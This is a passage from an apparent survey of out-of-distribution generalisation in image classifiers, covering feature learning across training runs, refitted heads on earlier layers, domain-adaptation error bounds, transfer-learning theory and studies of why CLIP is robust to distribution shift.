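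| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |

Four separate ResNet-50s score only 0.6 points higher on ImageNet than a single network four times as wide, but about 9 points higher on iNaturalist. The number of features doesn't explain these gains, because the wide network gives the head as many features as the four ResNet-50s combined and has four times as many weights as they do. Going from four networks to ten adds 0.2 points on ImageNet and 3.1 on iNaturalist.

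The comparison with four ResNet-50s trained as one network is less clear. The architecture is identical, but training the four separately gains 2.5 points on ImageNet itself, as much as on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Bottou found out why by fitting a head on each part of the jointly trained network. One part reached 74.3% on ImageNet, and the others reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. Once one part could classify the images, the others had little left to learn, so joint training had in effect produced a single ResNet-50.

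These gains are for new tasks, a bigger change than most of the shifts discussed so far. Camelyon17, which tests on slides from a new hospital, is closer to the usual problem. Ordinary training averaged 66.6% there over five repeats, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Starting from the features of 20 runs raised the average to 76.5% and cut the standard deviation to 0.5. Distilling the 20 networks into one of normal size, by training it to reproduce their outputs, gave 73.2%. This suggests that a normal-sized network can hold more useful features than ordinary training gives it, although the spread of the results makes the size of the gain uncertain. Bonsai, an earlier method from the same group that is designed to find different features in each round of training, reached 78.2% with only two rounds.

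Shah and colleagues found that ensembles of separately trained networks did not overcome simplicity bias, because every network ignored the slab cues. This is compatible with Zhang and Bottou's results if changing the seed changes which of several similarly easy cues a network learns. When one cue is far easier than the rest, every run learns only that cue, so repeating the training does not help.

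### How fast each feature grows

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the case where two cues are equally simple but differ in reliability. In their model, a core cue disagrees with the label with probability α in every training domain, and a spurious cue disagrees with probability β, which varies between domains. They proved that a two-layer convolutional network trained in the ordinary way learns both cues. If the spurious cue is more reliable on average, its weight grows faster at every step.

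At the start of training, the network's outputs are close to zero, so every example counts equally and each cue grows in proportion to its correlation with the label. This correlation is 1 − 2α for the core cue and 1 − 2β for the spurious one. If the core cue is right 75% of the time and the spurious cue 85%, the correlations are 0.5 and 0.7, so the spurious cue starts out growing 1.4 times as fast. The core cue still grows, and a refitted head can use it.

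This theorem supports the view that ordinary features often suffice, and it does not conflict with Shah and colleagues' theorem, in which one cue is harder than the other. However, it simplifies a great deal. The network in the main theorem has no nonlinearity, so its two layers amount to a linear classifier, and each cue is a single direction in the input.

Chen and colleagues then proved that a strong invariant risk minimisation penalty, applied from the start of training, keeps the network from learning either cue. When the penalty is applied after enough ordinary training, it strengthens the core cue and weakens the spurious one. If the network has barely learned the core cue by then, the penalty weakens that cue too. This may be one reason why such objectives helped so little on DomainBed.

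Their own method, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), tries to make the network learn more features before anyone applies a robust objective. After each round, it splits the training data into examples the network gets right and examples it gets wrong. It then adds a new head w_k and continues training the backbone φ to minimise

max over wrong sets A of ℓ_A(w_k, φ) + λ Σ ℓ_R(w_i, φ).

The first term is the new head's loss on the set of errors it handles worst, which pushes the backbone to learn features it lacks. The sum runs over the sets R that earlier heads w_i classified correctly and penalises the backbone for losing the features those heads use. Training stops when a new round no longer fits the data.

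On a coloured-digit task in which colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, invariant risk minimisation reached 59.8% on frozen ordinary features and 70.6% on frozen FeAT features. A network trained without the colour cue reached 72.0%. Freezing the features explains part of the gap, since the same objective reached 67.3% when it could also change the ordinary backbone. FeAT's features were of no use with a head fitted in the ordinary way, which still followed colour and scored only 17.3%.

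Results on natural data are weaker. Chen and colleagues refitted heads on ordinary and FeAT features for five benchmarks, using data from the shifted distribution. FeAT's largest gain was 1.6 points, on the satellite images of FMoW (from 42.0% to 43.5%), and the standard deviations were about as large. On CivilComments, the refitted heads scored 77.3% with either set of features. But without refitting, FeAT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 55.5% to 68.1%. If the best head does equally well on both sets of features, this gain must come mainly from lower head error. FeAT repeatedly trains on misclassified comments, which could reduce head error for the same reason that giving extra weight to a network's errors helps when refitting a head.

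### Heads on earlier layers

All of these experiments use features from the last layer before the head. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) instead fitted linear heads on the earlier layers of published networks, leaving the networks unchanged. They fitted some heads on the original training data and others on labelled data from the shifted distribution.

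The heads fitted on the original training data benefited most from moving to an earlier layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA, and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious cues. These heads learned from the same biased images as the original classifiers. But Uselis and Oh used shifted validation data to choose the layer, and someone with such data could fit a head on it instead. On Waterbirds, a head fitted on the last layer with all the available shifted data reached 93.9%. Choosing a layer may still help when labels are scarce, because with 3% or less of the shifted data, heads on earlier layers beat heads on the last layer by 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27 on MultiCelebA.

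When the heads were trained on plenty of shifted data, the best earlier layer on Waterbirds reached 94.0%, almost the same as the last layer. The last layer had therefore lost no useful information about the birds, and the earlier layers' advantage with biased training data came from lower head error. In other cases the last layer did lose information. Even with ample data for the heads, earlier layers of ResNets beat the last layer by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on both MultiCelebA and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For vision transformers, the difference was at most 1.3 points.

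To explain the head error, Uselis and Oh compared the average feature-space distance between a group's training and test images with the average distance among its training images. For rare groups, the test images were unusually far from the training images in the last layer but not in earlier ones. A network that has memorised its few blond men may place them correctly for their label without doing the same for new blond men. A head fitted on the memorised features then gets no signal to change its weights, because the blond men in the training set no longer look like exceptions.

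Retraining more of the network can work worse than retraining only the linear head. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the whole last block of a ResNet-50 from scratch on balanced images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 83.0%, compared with 88.3% when they retrained only the last layer. There were probably too few images to learn that many weights.

The size of the shift affects which layer is best. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, fitted heads throughout pretrained vision transformers and found that deeper layers did worse mainly because the new data differed from the pretraining data. The best features came from inside a block's feedforward network when the shift was large, and from the normalised output of its attention module when the shift was small. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) likewise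 reports that the best layer moves earlier as the shift grows. It connects this to the *tunnel effect*, in which later layers compress features that earlier layers have already made linearly separable. A later section covers the best layer in language models.

### Never learned, or learned and discarded

A useful feature may be missing from the last layer because the network never learned it, learned it but lost it later in training, or computes it in an earlier layer and removes it in later ones. A feature that training never produces requires other data, pretraining or a new objective. An engineer could recover a feature lost during training from a saved copy of the network, and one removed by later layers by attaching the head to an earlier layer.

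Several results suggest that networks lose features during training. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of a network during a single run with large training steps and joined their features. On tasks with one or five labelled images per class, this worked about as well as joining features from five separate runs and clearly better than the best single copy. They concluded that networks learn features during training and then lose them. Weight decay seems to contribute. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one trained with it (91.4% against 94.9%), but its features gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 (49.7% against 29.2%). Chen and colleagues saw a more sudden loss when they ran FeAT for one round too many on coloured digits. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 10.1% under shift, and from 88% to 44% on the examples that the earlier head had classified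 correctly.

None of these experiments follows a particular feature over time. To do that, a researcher could train a network on Dominoes with a perfect spurious cue, save copies throughout training, and fit a head for the harder cue on balanced images at every layer of every copy. The researcher would also need two reference networks with the same architecture. One, trained on the easy half alone, would show how well a head can do with features learned without the harder cue, and the other, trained on the harder half alone, would show the best result to expect. The first comparison matters most in the early layers, which stay close to the pixels and so keep a lot of information that the network has not learned to use.

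If the heads never beat the first reference at any layer or time, the network never learned the cue. If they beat it midway through training but not later, the network learned the cue and lost it. If an early layer of the finished network beats its reference but the last layer does not, the later layers removed the cue. For cars and trucks, Kirichenko and colleagues compared heads on the last layer of finished networks with the first reference. The heads did no better, which fits a cue that was never learned but does not rule out the other two explanations.

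### Why ordinary features can still be enough

Most of the evidence that one run learns too few features comes from conditions different from those in the refitted-head experiments. Waterbirds and CelebA contain some training images that break the spurious correlation, and in Dominoes even 1% of such images was enough. Pretraining also supplies features that the training set alone would not. Without pretraining, a refitted head in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 53.9% on the worst group of Waterbirds.

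Whether one run learns enough features also depends on the task. On Waterbirds, a refitted head predicts the same label as the original head, so ordinary training already favored features for that label. ImageNet's labels did not require a network to separate most of the species in iNaturalist, where joining the features from several runs helped most.

Both sides have results on Camelyon17, and together they suggest that a single run learns nearly everything a linear head needs, although the two groups' training runs were not identical. When Chen and colleagues fitted a new head on ordinary features using slides that included the test hospital, it scored 95.1%, and FeAT's features added only 0.1 points. Joining the features from 20 runs raised accuracy on the new hospital by about 10 points, but this may be because a head fitted only on the original hospitals is less likely to depend on a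 few unreliable features when it has many more to draw on.

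## What theory says about features, heads and transfer

Extra features can help because the network lacked them or because they make a good head easier to fit. Theorists often study a simpler problem with fixed features. They fit a head on labelled data from a *source* distribution and ask how large its error can be on a *target* distribution. The best-known general answer seems to support working on the features, but a two-feature example shows a gap in that argument.

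### An upper bound on target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for problems with two classes. For every head h in a chosen class, such as all linear heads on given features,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the head's errors on the source and the target. The *joint error* λ is the lowest value of ε_S(v) + ε_T(v) that any single head v can reach. Any two heads give different labels on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The *divergence* d(S, T) is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of heads.

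To prove the bound, let h* be the head that reaches the joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two heads disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

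This looks like a strong argument for better features. Fixing the features and the class of heads also fixes the divergence and the joint error. A different head can then lower only the source error, which is usually already small after ordinary training. Lowering the rest of the bound requires features that make the two domains look more alike or let one head work well on both.

Unlabelled data are enough for a rough estimate of the divergence. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If its average error is e, the estimate of ½ d(S, T) is 1 − 2e, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it is always right. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on the task of classifying Amazon reviews of five kinds of product as positive or negative. With clothing reviews as the target, source domains that were easier to tell apart from the target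 also gave higher target error.

However, the bound is too loose to predict error rates. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound could not guarantee an error below 50%, the rate of random guessing between two classes. A finite sample adds an allowance of 4√((2D log 2m + log(2/δ))/m), where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, D measures how flexible the heads are, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. For linear heads on the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, D is 2,049, and the allowance stays above 10 percentage points until m passes 100 million.

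### Heads with similar bounds and very different errors

A more basic problem is that lowering an upper bound does not necessarily lower the error, and a head with a higher bound can have a much lower error. For instance, in the earlier example, the trained head followed the background cue, which was right 95% of the time in training but 50% in the test, even though the bird cue was right 90% of the time in both.

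With only two cues, we can calculate every term of the bound. The cues disagree on 14% of training images and 50% of test images, and no other pair of heads gives a larger gap, so half the divergence is 36 points. The best joint head follows the bird and is wrong on 10% of images in each domain, which makes λ 20 points. The table also gives results for two changes to the cues. Training picks the head the same way in each row.

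| Bird cue right | Background cue right in training | Source error | Half the divergence | Joint error | Upper bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 36% | 20% | 61% | 50% |
| 98% | 95% | 2% | 43% | 4% | 49% | 2% |
| 98% | 99% | 1% | 47% | 4% | 52% | 50% |

In the original example, a head that follows the bird has a higher source error, 10%, and therefore a higher bound, 66%, but its actual target error is only 10%. Using the bound to choose between the two heads would therefore select the wrong one. Changing the head lowers target error by 40 points, although by the earlier argument a new head could lower source error by at most 5 points.

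If both cues are right 95% of the time in training, the two heads have the same source error, 5%, and the same bound, about 56%. On the target, one head is wrong 5% of the time and the other 50%. The bound has to hold for the worse head, and nothing in it distinguishes the two.

With the bird cue at 98%, ordinary training produces a head that follows the bird, as it did earlier at 97%. The joint error has fallen, but the divergence has grown because the cues now agree more often in training. If the background also becomes more reliable in training, at 99%, its weight rises to 4.60, above the bird's 3.89, and the head fails again, even though the bird cue is as good as before. Better features therefore help an ordinary head when they make the core cue stronger relative to the spurious one in the training data.

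The joint error λ is still useful as an upper bound on the feature error, since by definition some head has a target error of at most λ. Features with a small joint error are therefore good features in the sense used so far. The bound also includes the divergence because we don't know which of the heads that do well on the source also does well on the target.

### Matched features can still transfer badly

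Many methods of *domain adaptation*, which use unlabelled target data during training, follow the bound fairly directly. They train the backbone to make source and target features similarly distributed while keeping the source error low. This reduces both parts of the bound that can be measured without target labels, but the joint error can grow unnoticed because measuring it requires those labels. The domain-matching objectives in DomainBed similarly align features across training domains.

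In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) gave an example in which the input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 if x is above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 for every x between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

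Now suppose the backbone adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match. But the label is 1 for features above ½ in the source and below ½ in the target. Any prediction a head makes for a given feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always add up to 100%, and a head with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

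The bound still holds here, because the joint error has risen from 0 to 1. The backbone turned a covariate shift that one rule could handle into a concept shift that no single head can. Zhao and colleagues also proved a bound that replaces λ with a measure of how much the two domains' labelling rules differ. If those rules agree on the features, matching the distributions and achieving a low source error are enough for a low target error, but the backbone can make the rules disagree.

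Matching also fails when the classes are not equally common in the two domains. Suppose half the source images and 90% of the target images are positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any head predicts "positive" equally often in both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 40 points. For imperfect matching, Zhao and colleagues proved that

ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (J_label − J_feature)²,

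where each J is a distance between the two domains, from 0 to 1, for the labels or for the features, and J_label is the larger of the two. This is weaker than the direct argument when the match is perfect. In the same example it guarantees only about 7 points of combined error, but it also applies when the features match only partly.

In experiments on three collections of digits, Zhao and colleagues trained a backbone so that a second network could not tell the domains apart. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first 10 iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The theorem is a plausible explanation for the decline because class frequencies differ between the collections. The decline could have other causes, though the researchers saw a similar pattern after they deliberately unbalanced datasets.

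*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another example, in which matching the feature distributions does worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have produced a classifier that worked on the target. Removing some differences between domains can still help. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that high-dimensional features often contain information that separates the domains but is irrelevant to the label. Removing it brings the domains closer without losing information about the label. But unlabelled target data don't show which differences are irrelevant.

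### A model in which the head is the problem

Rosenfeld and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that ordinary training has already found good features and that domains differ only in how they distort those features. Their method, DARE, rescales each domain's features before fitting a single head, and under this model it is the best choice in a precise sense.

Let x be the frozen features of an input from domain e. In the model, x comes from hidden features z:

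z = z₀ + b_e,  x = A_e z,  and y = 1 if β*·z + η ≥ 0.

The vector b_e is the average of the hidden features in domain e, and z₀ varies around zero. The matrix A_e stretches and rotates the hidden features, and η is random noise. The weights β* are the same in every domain. If we knew A_e for a new domain, we could undo it and apply β* there.

DARE estimates A_e from the covariance of the domain's features. The covariance does not determine A_e completely, because rotating the hidden features before applying A_e leaves the covariance unchanged. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore assume that domains don't differ by such a rotation. The assumption that domains share β* is equally strong. In Zhao and colleagues' example, both domains have the same variance, so DARE would rescale them identically and leave the labels reversed.

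The average b_e of a new domain is also unknown, so DARE requires the head to give all classes equal scores at the average of each training domain. For linear regression, the solution is then β*, except that the head ignores every direction in which the training averages varied. For logistic regression with normally distributed hidden features, the solution points in the same direction but may be shorter.

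The theorem concerns an adversary who sees the head and then picks the worst test domain. The new average can have length at most ρ. The adversary can change the features freely in the directions that the head ignores. In the other directions, the errors in the rescaling must stay small enough that the true weights still beat a head that always outputs zero. A last condition limits how far the rescaling errors mix the two sets of directions. Under these limits, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the DARE head is *minimax*, meaning that no other head has a lower worst-case risk. If there is no mixing, that risk is

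(1 + ρ²) ‖β*‖²,

measured as squared error in the log-odds.

This guarantee doesn't imply high accuracy. When there is no mixing, a head with all weights at zero, which treats both classes as equally likely for every input, has exactly the same worst-case risk. The adversary can make the rescaling so inaccurate that the DARE head is hardly better than that. The theorem is still a reason to drop the directions in which domain averages vary. DARE is more useful in milder cases. When the rescaling is exact, only the ignored directions contribute any error.

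A second theorem shows that r training domains are enough to identify all r directions in which domain averages can vary, provided the averages are linearly independent. With fewer domains, the extra risk shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√E, where E is the number of domains, once E exceeds a measure of how many directions matter most. PACS offers three training domains at a time, so their averages can span at most three of a ResNet-50's 2,048 feature directions. This fits the earlier finding that DARE gains far less than a head fitted with labelled images from the test domain.

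Rosenfeld and colleagues tested parts of the model. The average covariance of the training domains was close to that of the unseen test domain. When they fitted a separate head for each domain, rescaling the features made those heads much more similar, as expected if the domains share one β*. Accuracy fell when they left out either the rescaling or the condition on the averages. With unlabelled test images, DARE could estimate the test covariance directly, but the guarantee for that version requires on the order of d² images for d features, or about 4 million for a ResNet-50.

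### Why a few labels can be enough for a new head

Labels from the target distribution make most of these assumptions unnecessary, and it often takes surprisingly few of them. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, analysed a two-stage procedure. An engineer first learns features from t training tasks with n examples each, then freezes them and fits a head for a new task with m examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, the extra error on the new task is at most of the order of

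(1/ν) √((C_F + t·C_H)/(n·t)) + √(C_H/m).

C_F and C_H measure the complexity of the features and the head, and ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. The number of new examples, m, appears only in √(C_H/m), so once the training tasks have supplied enough data, the number of new labels needed depends only on the complexity of the head. Learning the task from scratch would require enough labels to learn both the features and the head.

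For logistic regression with d inputs, r linear features and m labels, the relevant term in the error bound is √(r/m) with good features and √(d/m) without them. If an image has 150,000 inputs and a task depends on 2,000 features, having already learned the features reduces the labels needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 75.

The diversity term is there because a training task gives information only about the features it uses. If no training task uses a feature, the backbone can replace it with something else without doing worse in training, and a later task that depends on it will fail. For linear heads, diversity means that the weight vectors of the training tasks cover every direction in feature space. A task with two classes, such as Waterbirds, covers one direction. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover at most 999, which helps explain why pretraining on it transfers so much better.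 Even 999 directions would not cover 2,048 independent features, so the theorem applies only if fewer of them matter.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every task. This suits a new question about familiar pictures, such as sorting ImageNet photographs by a new set of labels, but not a move from photographs to sketches. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, relaxed the assumption for linear features and squared error. Without logarithmic factors, their bound on the extra error is of the order of

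σ² (k·d/(c·n·T) + k/m),

where T is the number of training tasks with n examples each, k is the number of features, σ² is the noise in the labels, and m is again the number of new examples. Learning from scratch would give σ²·d/m.

The constant c measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. In every direction, the source variance must be at least c times the target variance. If all the training pictures were grey and the new ones were in colour, c would be zero and the guarantee would disappear, since nothing in training constrains how the features treat colour. For neural networks, Du and colleagues again assume that all tasks share one input distribution. The theory is therefore weakest for the large changes in appearance found in DomainBed.

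The parameter counts also don't fully explain the results of last-layer retraining. The k/m term suggests that a head needs more labels than features, but Kirichenko and colleagues fitted one on 2,048 features with balanced sets of only 532 Waterbirds images. One explanation is that the features vary mostly in a few directions. Du and colleagues prove a version of the result for heads with small weights that doesn't involve the number of features. It depends on how concentrated the variance is and whether the training tasks need only a few combinations of inputs.

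Another explanation is that the head uses few features, which the penalty in Kirichenko and colleagues' method favours. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that if the true rule depends on k of n features, the number of examples needed grows with k log n. Doubling the number of available features therefore adds very little to the number of examples needed. The theorem assumes that the labels have no noise and that the learned rule fits all the training examples.

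The same theorem's guarantee also holds for any test distribution that stays close enough to the training distribution, in a technical sense, on the features that the learned rule or the true rule uses. All other features can change freely. If the learned head uses only the bird, new backgrounds don't matter. If it also uses the background, the condition has to hold for backgrounds too, and those are what change on Waterbirds.

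An engineer with some target labels must also decide whether to keep training on the old data. Ben-David and colleagues analysed training that gives weight α to target error and 1 − α to source error. Source examples reduce random error but add a bias that does not shrink as their number grows. For a linear classifier on 1,600 word features, with a total divergence typical of their review data, the best α reaches 1 at about 3,130 target examples, beyond which even unlimited source data would do harm. That number depends on a loose bound, but in their experiments the α that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error.

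In all these results, the features stay frozen while the new head is fitted. Later sections cover how fine-tuning can distort good features and what an analysis of logistic regression shows about the benefits of pretraining.

### When contrastive features transfer

Domain matching tries to remove the differences between domains from the features. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, found this unnecessary. They used *contrastive pretraining*, which makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the backbone to give both versions similar features and different pictures different ones. They pretrained on unlabelled pictures from both domains, then fine-tuned on labelled source pictures alone. The results were competitive with strong domain-adaptation methods, although the features still differed between domains. They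 attribute this to the features representing domain and class separately, which lets a head use the class and ignore the domain.

An invented example shows how this can happen. The data are photographs and sketches of cats and dogs, with two altered versions of each picture. In 90% of pairs, both versions appear to belong to the same group. In 4% only the animal seems to change, in 5% only the style, and in 1% both. The backbone has room for two features, each +1 or −1, and learns the two on which paired versions agree most often.

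A feature for the animal agrees in 95% of pairs and a feature for the style in 94%. A third feature, which is +1 for dog photographs and cat sketches and −1 for the other two groups, agrees in only 91%, so the backbone learns animal and style. The style feature is the same for every photograph, so it doesn't help a head trained only on photographs, and a penalty on large weights reduces its weight to zero. So the head works just as well on sketches.

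If two of the numbers are swapped, so that only the style changes in 1% of pairs and both the style and the animal change in 5%, the mixed feature agrees in 95% of pairs, the style in 94% and the animal in 91%. The backbone learns the mixed feature and the style. The mixed feature separates dogs from cats perfectly among photographs, but it has the opposite sign among sketches. A head that is fitted on photographs and uses only the mixed feature therefore gets every sketch wrong, much as in Zhao and colleagues' example. Transfer in this example depends on whether altering a picture is more likely to change only its style than both its style and its animal.

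*Beyond Separability* (2022) includes a result of this kind for many pictures, using a random walk between pictures linked by such alterations. Under the paper's assumptions, a walk that starts in one class of the target domain is more likely to reach the same class in the source domain than any other class there. This holds up to a certain number of steps, which is higher when links between matching classes are strong and links between different classes are weak. A sketch of a dog doesn't have to look much like a photograph of one, as long as enough intermediate pictures connect them.

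These results don't carry over directly to CLIP, whose contrastive training pairs pictures with captions instead of with altered copies of themselves. They also require pretraining on unlabelled pictures from the target domain, so they offer no guarantee for a domain absent from the pretraining data.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Several of these conditions involve quantities that an engineer can measure. Others depend on target labels or on features that nobody observes.

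| Condition | Data needed to check it | Limits of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Small divergence | Unlabelled inputs from both domains | A trained domain classifier tends to give too low an estimate |
| Small joint error | Labelled target inputs | The same labels could be used to fit a head |
| Similar class frequencies | A random labelled sample of the target | Rare classes need a larger sample |
| Test covariance close to the training average (DARE) | Unlabelled target inputs | It doesn't show that the label rule is shared |
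| Shared label rule after rescaling (DARE) | Labels from every domain, including the target | Agreement among training domains is only indirect evidence |
| Diverse training tasks | Weights of the training heads | These describe the learned features, and the true ones are unknown |
| Stronger links between matching classes (contrastive features) | Class labels in both domains | The links depend on how pretraining alters pictures |

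The domain classifier underestimates the divergence even in the two-cue example. Half the divergence there is 36 points, but the best linear domain classifier gives an estimate of only 18. The domains differ in whether the cues agree, which no single linear rule on the two cues can detect.

Ben-David and colleagues argued, without measuring it, that the joint error was small in their experiments on product reviews, because a classifier that gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight should work for any product. They noted that anyone with enough target labels to estimate the joint error accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues came close to measuring it on DomainBed with their "cheating" heads, since adding such a head's source and target errors would give an upper estimate.

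In the bird example, no amount of unlabelled target data can show which of the two heads is better. Each of the four combinations of bird cue and background cue makes up a quarter of the test images, and these proportions would be the same if the bird cue had lost its link to the label and the background cue had kept it. A few labels are much more informative. On 20 labelled test images, the head that uses the bird cue would make about 2 errors and the head that uses the background cue about 10.

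## Whether pretrained features generalise or their training data covered the test

Labelled test images can show that a backbone's features work on new data, but not why. Zero-shot CLIP did very well on the paintings and cartoons in ImageNet-R, but it was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, where such pictures are common. Its features may be general enough to work on styles absent from its training data, or that data may have included so many similar pictures that ImageNet-R was hardly a shift.

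If pretrained features generalise, a web-trained backbone should also help with pictures that are rare online, such as scans from a new kind of microscope. But if CLIP did well on cartoons because its training data included similar images, its score is weak evidence that it would work on the scans.

Both explanations are plausible. A network trained on ImageNet only has to separate 1,000 classes in photographs, and texture is often enough for that. Matching hundreds of millions of varied pictures to captions requires features that work for many subjects and styles, and these should also be useful for a new style. But researchers chose ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch because they differ from ImageNet, and they may not differ from images on the web.

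### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier ImageNet models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of its effective robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used to produce the classification head, and the contrastive loss.

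To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, they needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. They trained CLIP models on the captions and ordinary classifiers on the labels of the same images. Both followed roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the original CLIP's robustness. Starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from all 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

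The best of these caption-trained models scored only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so low that a difference would be hard to detect. Fang and colleagues also experimented with YFCC-15M, a collection on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. They took a backbone trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method, and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. This network was nearly as robust as CLIP trained on the same collection, without any language model. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

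Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness, so the loss doesn't seem to be the cause either. They also tested the prompts in over a hundred experiments with different wordings and class names. Some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and mixing in random guesses has the same effect. They ran no new experiment on dataset size, relying instead on the earlier finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on a random subset moves a model along the line but not off it. That leaves the choice of images as the main cause.

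Captions may still help in other ways. Fang and colleagues point out that they let engineers use varied pictures that nobody has labelled. Captions also seem to help with class imbalance. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on how common the class is in training than an ordinary classifier's does, and that more descriptive captions weakened this dependence further. Part of the effect doesn't require language. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch, and Wen and colleagues got a similar benefit by training an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step.

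The finding that the images matter most fits both explanations of CLIP's robustness, because a varied collection could teach general features or could include images from the test domains.

### Mixing data sources

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six sources of captioned images, each with 5 to 15 million examples. No source was best on every shift. Pictures from the stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, while pictures from the forum site Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and places.

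Training on a mix of YFCC and LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, did not combine the strengths of the two sources. With 7.5 million images from each, effective robustness was between the levels that 15 million images from either source produced. Using all 30 million gave the same intermediate level, and changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

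This fits the coverage explanation, because adding images from a source with few drawings reduces the share of drawings in the training data. But it doesn't rule out general features. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the outputs of two models, one trained on each source, and got about the same robustness as with one model trained on the mixture. Averaging gives each model's output a fixed weight, whereas Zhang and Bottou joined the features of several networks and trained a new head to weight them. The two sources may therefore have produced complementary features even if averaging the outputs didn't reveal it. The larger mixture may also still give the more accurate model overall.

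### Removing the most similar images

If the coverage explanation is right, CLIP should do much worse on the test when it is trained without the images that resemble the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this on LAION in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their features in an existing CLIP model.

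LAION contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 69% of sketches correctly when LAION contained a near-duplicate and 35% when even the closest LAION image was a poor match. This doesn't prove that the similar images caused the higher accuracy, because an unusual sketch may be harder to recognise anyway.

To test the cause directly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images and trained new models from scratch. Let s(t, x) be the similarity between test image t and training image x. They deleted a LAION image x if, for any test image t,

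s(t, x) > max over ImageNet training images z of s(t, z).

The researchers started with 200 million LAION images, from which they had already removed near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. They then pruned the web images so that none was closer to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet photograph was.

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch deleted 8.3 million training images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on it from 50.2% to 44.8%. Pruning for ImageNet-R deleted 5.7 million and lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch scored 68.3% on ImageNet. Going by the trend line for networks trained only on ImageNet, a model with that ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, about 31 points less than the pruned CLIP model. The training images most similar to the test set therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. Mayilvahanan and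 colleagues concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because its dataset was large and varied, though they noted that they had not removed any domain entirely.

### Removing a whole domain

The same group did this in a later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine textures, as photographs do, while renditions such as sketches and paintings have flat or simplified textures. They used most of these labels to train domain classifiers, then kept only the LAION images that the classifiers sorted with high confidence, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

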